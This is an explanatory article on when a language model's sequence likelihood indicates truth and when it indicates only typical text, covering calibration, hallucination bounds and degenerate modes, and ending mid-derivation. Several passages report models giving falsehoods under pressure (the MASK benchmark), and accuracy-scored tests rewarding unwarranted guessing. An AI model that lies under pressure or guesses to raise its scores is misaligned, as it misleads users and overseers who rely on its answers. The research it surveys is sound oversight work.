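# When a language model's sequence likelihood tracks truth and when it only tracks typical text

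## What a model's probability for a text measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting a large neural network until it predicts well how the texts in a huge collection continue. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on such models. The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text, it gives a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities sum to one. To write, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

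Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of its whole output with little extra computation. An overseer, meaning a person or system that has to judge what a model produces, may want to treat a high probability as a sign of truth when there is no answer key to check against. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, explain that models learn from mostly correct text, so correct continuations should be likelier than incorrect ones, but they call this intuition too simple because methods that search for the most likely text often produce worse answers. The overseer therefore needs to know when a high probability shows that a text is correct or honest and when it shows only that the text is typical.

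### From tokens to whole texts

The chain rule of probability leads from single tokens to whole texts. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product is the sequence likelihood. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a model gives these invented probabilities to the answer "It is Canberra":

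| Token | Probability, given what comes before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| (end of answer) | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.324 (product) | −1.13 (sum) |

The end marker counts as a token. Without it, the product would be the probability that an answer *begins* with these three words.

The logarithm of the sequence likelihood is the log-probability, here −1.13, and a value closer to zero means a likelier text. Researchers prefer it because the raw products become very small. An ordinary 500-token essay whose tokens were on average as predictable as these would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, −0.28 in the example, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 0.75 per token. This is the usual form of length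 normalization, and it can reverse a ranking, as the next example shows.

A decoding method is the rule for picking tokens. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which does not guarantee the most likely text, called the mode. Suppose the first token is "It" with probability 0.5, "Canberra" with 0.4 and "Sydney" with 0.05, and a few other tokens share the rest. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and produces the answer in the table, which has likelihood 0.324. The bare answer "Canberra", followed by the end marker at 0.9, has a higher likelihood of 0.36, although it is less likely per token, with a mean log-probability of −0.51. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once to catch such cases.

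Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the options after "It is" are "Canberra" at 0.8, "Sydney" at 0.15 and a third city at 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 raises "Canberra" to 0.96. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Other common methods discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Zenn and Geiping treat all of these as ways of shifting probability toward outputs that are already likely under the model, so the value of many decoding methods depends on whether likely outputs are right.

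Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average negative log-probability of everything the model might produce: H = −Σ p log p. For the three cities at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it is 0.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Three equally likely cities would give 1.10, and complete certainty would give 0.

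One can compute entropy over tokens, whole texts or answers. Entropy over texts differs from entropy over answers because many texts can give the same answer. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" belong to one semantic class, the set of all wordings that give the same answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the likelihoods of all the wordings in its class. These two wordings contribute 0.36 + 0.324 = 0.684, and others add a little more. A model's likelihood for a single text covers only one wording, so a correct answer in a roundabout wording can easily be less likely than the wrong answer "Sydney", which has likelihood 0.045 here.

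### The same text under different training

A base model is trained only to predict text. Ideally, the probability it assigns to a continuation matches how often that continuation follows the preceding text in writing like its training data. Most people use post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further on example responses to instructions, human preferences between responses, or rewards for tasks with checkable answers. A post-trained model's probabilities no longer estimate how often people write something.

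Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, explain the difference with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. When a base model completes a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how often people write the word in such sentences, and people may write about heads more often than coins land heads. A post-trained model that has to guess the outcome does best by always guessing heads, so training for accuracy pushes the probability toward 1, and neither model's probability has to be 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that the probability of generating an answer should not be read as confidence in it, and that the poor calibration many researchers report after instruction tuning is therefore unsurprising.

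This argument is about what ideal training would produce. Real models fall short of that ideal, and their probabilities may still carry some information about correctness, though we can only find out how much by measuring it.

Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had successive training stages of the open model OLMo-2 write short stories, then scored the stories with both the base model and the final one. On stories from the preference-training stage, which neither scorer had written, the final model's mean log-probability was 0.567 nats per token higher than the base model's, making the same words about 1.8 times as probable per token. The change can be much larger when no answer is better than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports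 that when instruction-tuned models were asked to choose at random among equally good options, more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. A probability near 1 in this setting reflects a habit of the model, since no fact favors that option.

### Typical, correct, true, honest

Typicality is how ordinary a text is in its context, judged by the text the model learned from. Nik Khah and Bahreini measure it with the mean log-probability, sign reversed, under a "reader" model that sees the writing prompt and then the story. The prompt matters. When they scored texts without it, the one-word story "Silence" came out at 6.2 nats per token, since the reader had nothing from which to guess what was coming. (The typical set of information theory is a different notion: it contains the texts whose log-probability lies near the average for samples, and it often leaves out the mode.)

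A base model's likelihood measures typicality more or less by construction. It tracks truth only indirectly, to the extent that true statements are the typical ones in a given context. This is probably the case for the capital of Australia, but it may not be where many people are wrong. Wagner and Abend point out that if a tenth of a population's answers were "Earth is flat", a model that reproduced the population's spread of opinion would give that answer in about a tenth of its conversations, possibly with complete confidence.

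"Right" can mean correct, truthful or honest. Correctness is agreement with a reference answer or some other check, truthfulness is agreement with the world, and honesty is agreement with what the model itself represents as true. Suppose an exam's answer key wrongly lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Sydney" is correct by the key, but its statement is false. The answer is dishonest if the model represents Canberra as the capital and outputs "Sydney" because training rewarded agreement with keys like this one, but it is an honest mistake if the model has absorbed the common misconception. If that misinformed model answers "Canberra", say because the prompt asked for a lie, its statement is true but dishonest, and it is marked wrong.

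Errors in answer keys are common enough to affect test results. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. They could confirm only 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Studies of likelihood usually score answers against keys of this kind, so some apparent confident errors (wrong answers with high probability) may be errors in the key.

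Honesty is harder to measure because researchers must first find out what the model represents as true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. In their example, a football referee who relays a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. They grant that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems is controversial. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true.

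In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used models' behavior to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first raised a fact in a situation that pressured the model to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and a model that gave the same deliberate falsehood in both settings would pass as honest. Still, the opposite trends are good evidence that accuracy and honesty are separate quantities, so a signal that tracks one may be useless for measuring the other.

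### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an overseer turns a model's probabilities into a confidence score for each answer. The score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Neither property implies the other, as five made-up answers and two made-up scores show:

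| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Three of the five answers are right, so score A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Score B is badly overconfident, with an average of 0.97 against an accuracy of 0.60, yet it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. With all five answers in one bin, the error is 0 for A and 0.37 for B.

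The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. B gives the right answer higher confidence in all six, so its AUROC is 1. A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

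Scores can also be far too low. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a case in which confidence never exceeds 0.001 but AUROC is a perfect 1, meaning that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Raw sequence likelihoods of long answers are also too low to read as probabilities of being correct. A likelihood of 10⁻⁶¹ doesn't mean an essay is almost certainly wrong, so for long texts it makes sense to test whether the raw likelihood ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

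Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some questions with known answers, one can fit a curve that maps B's scores to realistic ones. This wouldn't help A because, as Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, recalibration that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Grimbly tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. The probabilities they gave to the answer letters ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.60, against 0.82 in English. To keep its error rate in the African languages down to its English level, a model could answer only 7.6 percent of the questions. Recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the true accuracy but didn't change that share. Part of the gap seems to come from difficulty, since the English probabilities also ranked answers poorly on the hardest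 English questions. The test used only the probabilities of single letters, so it avoided the complications that length and wording add.

Fitting a recalibration curve requires questions with known answers. An overseer who has none must either use a curve fitted to other questions and hope that it still applies, or rely on the ranking alone.

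## What training on likelihood does and does not promise about truth

A base model is trained only to make the texts in its training data as probable as possible. We can work out from this objective what the model's probabilities would mean if training succeeded completely.

### What minimizing cross-entropy reproduces

Developers measure progress toward the goal with the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to training text. Take one context. Let q(y) be the share of training documents in which the continuation y follows it, and p(y) the model's probability for y. The cross-entropy then splits into two sums:

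−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

The entropy −Σ q log q depends only on the text, so the model can't change it. The remaining sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't be negative. Because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, Σ q log(p/q) is at most Σ q(p/q − 1) = Σ p − Σ q, which is at most zero, and equality requires p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns each continuation a probability equal to its share of the training text, whether or not that continuation is true. This holds at every token, so by the chain rule it also holds for whole texts.

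Suppose 1,000 documents answer the same question, and 700 of them repeat a myth while 300 give the true answer. The best possible model gives the myth 0.7 and the truth 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gave the truth 0.9 would have a loss of 1.64 nats, so training would push it back toward the myth. Sampling from the ideal model produces the myth 70 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure rises to 84 percent, and greedy decoding produces nothing else. (TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, tests models for this kind of error.)

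The shares depend on the context, however. Say the documents are of two kinds:

| Context | Documents | Repeat the myth | State the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 800 | 680 (85%) | 120 (15%) |
| Reference articles | 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 300 (30%) |

If the prompt looks like the start of a reference article, the same ideal model assigns the true statement a probability of 0.9. Likelihood is higher for a true statement than for a false one only when writers in that context make the true statement more often.

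Writers don't have to be right most of the time for this to happen. If 40 percent of worked solutions to an arithmetic problem are correct and the other 60 percent are split evenly among twelve different wrong answers, the correct answer is eight times as likely as any wrong one. The correct answer is less likely to come out ahead of a myth, because people who believe the myth all give the same wrong answer. Likelihood can also mislead when no writer has said anything false. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) mentions earlier work in which language models leaned toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

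The argument assumes that a context recurs often enough for its continuations to have shares. Most long prompts never occur in the training text, so a real model has to generalize from similar ones, and the derivation doesn't show whether it will favor the truth. For simple facts, models seem to stay close to the ideal. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models fine-tuned on conflicting facts, so that each question had two competing answers. Across 1,000 conflicts in five phrasings, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. In the other three models, the averages differed by no more than 0.02. Without a conflict, GPT-2 XL gave the single answer a probability of 0.66.

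### Imitating text, reporting probabilities and predicting answers

An overseer may not want a perfect imitation of text. *Express Your Doubts*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Wagner and Abend, uses a biased coin to separate three distributions that a model's output could match. Suppose again that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and that 75 percent of the sentences written about such tosses report heads (an invented figure).

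| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | 0.75 | How often people write "heads" |
| Reporting the event's probability | 0.60 | How often the coin lands heads |
| Predicting the best answer | 1.00 | Which side is likelier |

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a model that always answers "heads" is right 60 percent of the time, while one that answers "heads" with probability 0.6 is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Maximizing accuracy therefore means always answering "heads" rather than matching the coin's odds.

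A model that imitates its training text gives an event's probability only if the text consists of faithful reports and each outcome appears in it as often as it happens. Wagner and Abend consider this unrealistic outside toy settings. When a model has to guess an outcome nobody has reported, its answers match the event's probability only if it estimates the odds correctly and draws its answers in proportion to that estimate. A model rewarded for accuracy has no reason to draw its answers that way.

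Wagner and Abend therefore say that counting the overconfidence of post-trained models as a calibration failure is a "category error". If they are right, the ideal predictor is useless to an overseer who looks only at likelihoods, because it would give probability 1 both to a guess with a 60 percent chance of being correct and to one with a 99 percent chance. Every comparison would be a tie, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The likelihoods of real post-trained models can rank answers only to the extent that the models fall short of this ideal.

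Wagner and Abend instead recommend "second-order prediction", in which the model states a probability as part of its answer, such as "heads, with 60 percent probability". The accurate response is then the probability itself, so rewarding accuracy no longer pushes the answer toward certainty. In the conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts*, they call this the only theoretically sound method, though the full text makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. They also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that listing options with their probabilities becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories. They attribute these problems to gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training can close, whereas token probabilities have the wrong target from the start.

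Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of probability differ. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe earlier findings that when a model is told a coin's bias, say 0.7 for heads, it repeats the figure correctly when asked, but its log-probabilities for the outcomes don't match it. They treat the mismatch as miscalibration that developers should fix. On Wagner and Abend's view, whether the mismatch is a fault depends on the request, because always answering "heads" is a mistake if the user wants a random draw but the best policy if the user wants a prediction.

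### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

The myth example puts the blame on false training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a base model can produce falsehoods at a predictable rate even if all its training text is true. Their proof concerns what they call factoids, arbitrary pieces of information that no rule can settle, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. Each training document contains at most one factoid, false factoids far outnumber true ones, and after training every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. The model writes without a prompt. With probability at least 99 percent over the training sets,

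hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate is how often the model generates a false factoid, and n is the number of training documents. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for factoids are from their frequencies in natural text, after grouping factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities. It counts a fact once however a text words it. The two remaining terms are small when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large. (The constants check out against the paper's general version, where a 1 percent chance of failure gives 300 and about 6.2, rounded up to 7.)

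The monofact rate, the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain an unseen fact. This is the Good–Turing estimator. It works because if you remove one document from the training set, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared once. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that occurs once, about half of future posts will contain facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half its probability to unseen factoids. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so about half of what it generates about lunches is false. These errors involve factoids absent from the training data, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how common the errors are.

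Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical pressure for facts that appear many times, which probably include most references to published articles, or for systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. When models get those wrong, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to errors of every kind by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of judging whether a text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and again assume that the training text contains no errors. The judging test draws half its items from the training distribution and half uniformly from E. To turn a language model into a judge, they call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. So the judge is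 nothing but a threshold on sequence likelihood. They show that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Probability that a text sampled from the model is an error |
| err_iiv | Share of the test ("Is-It-Valid") that the likelihood threshold gets wrong |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | Number of valid texts divided by the number of errors |
| δ | Gap between the model and the training distribution in how often a text's probability under the model is above the threshold |

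The proof starts from 2 err_iiv, which equals the share of valid training text below the threshold plus the share of E above it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as their share of E. The share of valid training text below the threshold exceeds the model's rate of generating text there by at most δ. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that rate, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

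A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date exceeds it, so δ is 0 and the judge rejects every date. The judge is wrong only about the correct date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but if writers always give the date, it would fail to predict the text and its δ would be 1.

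Read in the other direction, the inequality is also a modest argument for likelihood. If δ and |V|/|E| are negligible and the model errs in 4 percent of its outputs, the likelihood threshold misjudges at most 2 percent of the test. But the test draws its errors uniformly from E, while an overseer sees the errors that the model actually produces. A single falsehood with a probability of 0.04 could account for all of those. It would be far above the threshold but would barely affect the test result, because E may contain millions of items.

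For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier result to include prompts and "I don't know" answers. Their singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99 percent, err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the error rate is at least about 19 percent minus δ. With only 10,000 examples at the same singleton rate, the √N term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information. The paper summarizes the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them, but the singleton rate is a share of training examples,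 not of distinct people. If eight of ten examples are about Einstein and the other two are about people who appear once each, the rate is 20 percent, although two of the three people are singletons.

The conclusion then depends on whether δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be in base models, because δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy when all probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and training should find it. They stress that this applies only to base models. Published measurements show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also argues that tests scored by accuracy reward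 unwarranted guessing. If "I don't know" scores zero, even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score.

Experiments support the trade-off between calibration and errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) made models miscalibrated by concentrating their probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports simulations in which the novelty of the training data drove hallucination, as the theory predicts. Wagner and Abend object to calibration as the standard for generated answers, arguing that a model that aims at accuracy should always give its best guess. Their objection concerns what models should do and does not challenge the theorem about calibrated models.

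*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves a lower bound on how often a sampled statement is false, but the theorem does not imply that false statements have high probability. In the birthday example, each wrong date has a probability of 1/365, and an overseer who saw that number would have good reason to distrust the answer. Kalai and Vempala regard their result as consistent with work that detects hallucinations from token probabilities.

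### How predicting text can reward tracking truth

Minimizing cross-entropy may still lead a model to track truth, because the model has to match the text in each context, including what the document has already stated. If accurate statements tend to appear together, a model can predict the next statement better by inferring whether the document has been accurate so far. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

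The truth can become more likely than the myth that 70 percent of documents repeat, even if the prompt's style gives no hint of its source. The prompt might first make some unrelated claims, each of which reference articles get right 99 percent of the time and forum posts 50 percent of the time. After one correct claim, the ideal probability of the true answer rises from 0.30 to 0.40. After three, it is 0.64. A model can therefore rank the truth first even though most writers get it wrong, provided that it has learned from other documents which claims are correct. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect likelihood to do more than reflect popular opinion.

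Ravfogel and colleagues study the idea in a toy setting. Each training text gives one attribute for each of two subjects, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random. With ρ = 0.5 and 512 possible attributes, a model that ignores the first statement can give the correct second attribute a probability of only about 0.5. A model that checks the first statement against its memory can give it 0.998 if the first statement is correct and 0.002 if it is wrong. With very many attributes, this check reduces the loss by the entropy of a coin with bias ρ, which is 0.69 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.06 nats at ρ = 0.99.

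They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on such texts. At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches and gave them a probability near 1 even in false texts. A linear classifier could separate true from false texts using the model's internal activations only after about 7,500 batches. In a simplified version of the model, when the memorized attribute matches the one in the text, the two partly cancel. This leaves a shorter internal vector, and a normalization step scales up the prediction of the next attribute. When the two attributes differ, the prediction stays flat.

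Once the model had learned to tell true texts from false ones, it gave the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts, because this improved its predictions there. Meta's Llama-3-8B, trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly, with a probability for a correct answer that was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations in the direction that separated true from false sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. So a model may represent truth internally while its likelihoods follow the accuracy of the document so far. An overseer should expect likelihood to favor truth in a prompt full of accurate statements, but it may favor falsehood in one full of errors.

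The hypothesis depends on false claims clustering in real text, and the direct evidence for this is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09 percent of pairs against 0.044 percent). But these labels record whether an event happened according to the text. A correct report that a merger fell through makes the merger "certain-false", so the clustering may have little to do with inaccurate writing. The toy world also has random errors and defines the true attribute as the one that usually follows a subject, so a popular myth would count as true there.

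Training on likelihood seems to have trouble favoring truth when errors follow a consistent rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution his generator could have written, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50 percent. With random errors, the largest model in this experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59.0 percent. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on the size of the model, and between 46.7 and 49.3 percent on problems where the solutions had equal lengths. For random errors, comparing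 the correct solution only with the one error in the training data would have given 77.6 percent. That figure overstates the preference for truth because the model spreads its remaining probability over many wrong solutions.

The pattern has at least one exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, 55.6 percent of the probability went to the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, he also used a learnable rule to select which wrong answer appeared for each problem. The correct share fell from 5 points above 50 percent to 7 points below it, although the correct answer stayed likelier than the selected wrong one. These models are small and were trained only on narrow mathematical text, so how far a large model favors truth over an internally consistent myth is still unknown.

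## What turns up when one searches for the most likely text

A higher likelihood doesn't always mean a better text. When researchers searched translation, story-writing and instruction-following models for the mode, the single most likely text, they often found an empty string or a repetitive loop.

### Empty translations

A search can find a model's most likely text without checking every possible one. Each added token lowers the log-probability, so the search can drop an unfinished text as soon as it is less likely than the best complete one found so far. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used this method to find the exact most likely translation of each of 2,169 news sentences under an English–German model. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, that translation was empty, an end marker with nothing before it.

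Beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step never returned an empty translation. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the mode (the model's most likely translation), scored 2.1. Beam search did well only because it missed the mode in 57.7 percent of the sentences. A beam of 100 still missed it in 53.6 percent, and the translations got shorter and worse as the beam widened. With a larger model, the mode was empty less often (25.8 percent of sentences). The mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

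Stahlberg and Byrne then banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source. Many of the most likely translations that remained were only 30 to 50 percent as long as the source. They next fixed the length to that of the human translation instead. On the 48 percent of sentences used for this test, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0. When they fixed the length to the one beam search had chosen, the two methods tied. So the most likely translation of the right length was good, but the model's likelihoods didn't identify the right length.

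### Loops and the likelihood trap

Maximizing likelihood fails differently in open-ended writing than in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the content. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 762-million-parameter model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so a lower value means more likely text. They also counted how often a text ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

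| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The perplexities correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.68 for beam search and 0.08 for human text. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When it kept 64 or more partial texts at once, it stopped right after the prompt, much like the translation model. Plain sampling instead drifted into gibberish, because it sometimes draws from the thousands of very unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95 percent of the probability.

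They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Once a loop has started, another round barely lowers the text's log-probability, while new content lowers it by about 2.5 nats per token at the rate for human text. A search for likely text therefore tends to stay in the loop.

For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. The researchers call this pattern the likelihood trap. In one example, a continuation of a sports report at −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so a preference for short texts can't explain the decline. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the model's random samples had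 log-probabilities above the turning point. An overseer who sees only ordinary samples would therefore rarely encounter the trap, but one who picks the most likely of very many samples might.

### Why random samples miss the mode

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it would be expected roughly once in 10²² runs of 100 flips. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they account for 8 percent of all runs. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97 percent.

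In information theory, an outcome's information content is its negative log-probability. For the 100 flips, this averages 67.3 nats, which is the entropy. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads have between 63 and 71 nats and form a typical set. The all-heads sequence has only 51 nats and lies outside that set.

The coin example explains why sampling almost never produces the mode, but not why a language model's mode reads badly, since nothing is wrong with 100 heads in a row. Meister and colleagues propose a reason, which they call the expected information hypothesis. People use language to pass on information, so text with too little of it is dull and text with too much is hard to follow. Text that reads as human should therefore have information content close to the entropy of natural language, which they estimate with the model's entropy.

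They tested this on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and on news summaries from another model, BART. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 random samples. They then generated texts with a range of decoding methods, from greedy decoding to plain sampling, and had five people rate each one. The information content of the human-written texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information. Good texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did, and texts inside that band got higher ratings on average than texts outside it. The pattern was the same after dividing by length.

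This is good evidence that very likely text tends to be poor text, at least in models of that generation. It is weaker evidence that text is good when its information content is close to the model's entropy. A model's random samples match the entropy on average by definition, and Holtzman and colleagues found many of GPT-2's samples incoherent. The raters also judged the summaries for accuracy, but they judged the stories only for fluency and naturalness, so the story ratings don't bear on correctness. A false sentence can easily carry the expected amount of information. Meister and colleagues also point out that the theorems about typical sets don't strictly apply to language models, because the models aren't the kind of stationary random process the theorems assume.

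The same idea applies to models post-trained to earn a higher reward while staying close to the base model. In the ideal case, a text's log-probability under the post-trained model is its log-probability under the base model plus a multiple of its reward, minus a constant. Typical samples from the post-trained model all have about the same log-probability under it, so those with a higher reward must be less likely under the base model. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves a version of this for large collections of samples. If the reward measures something an overseer cares about, the base model's likelihood may therefore rank the post-trained model's outputs in the wrong order.

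### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that degenerate modes don't require any fault in the model. Suppose a prompt has N valid answers, all equally common in the training data. A share ε of the examples is noise, drawn evenly from M bad outputs such as an empty string or a copy of the prompt. A perfectly trained model gives each valid answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output ε/M. A bad output is the mode when

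ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which is the same as ε > M/(M + N).

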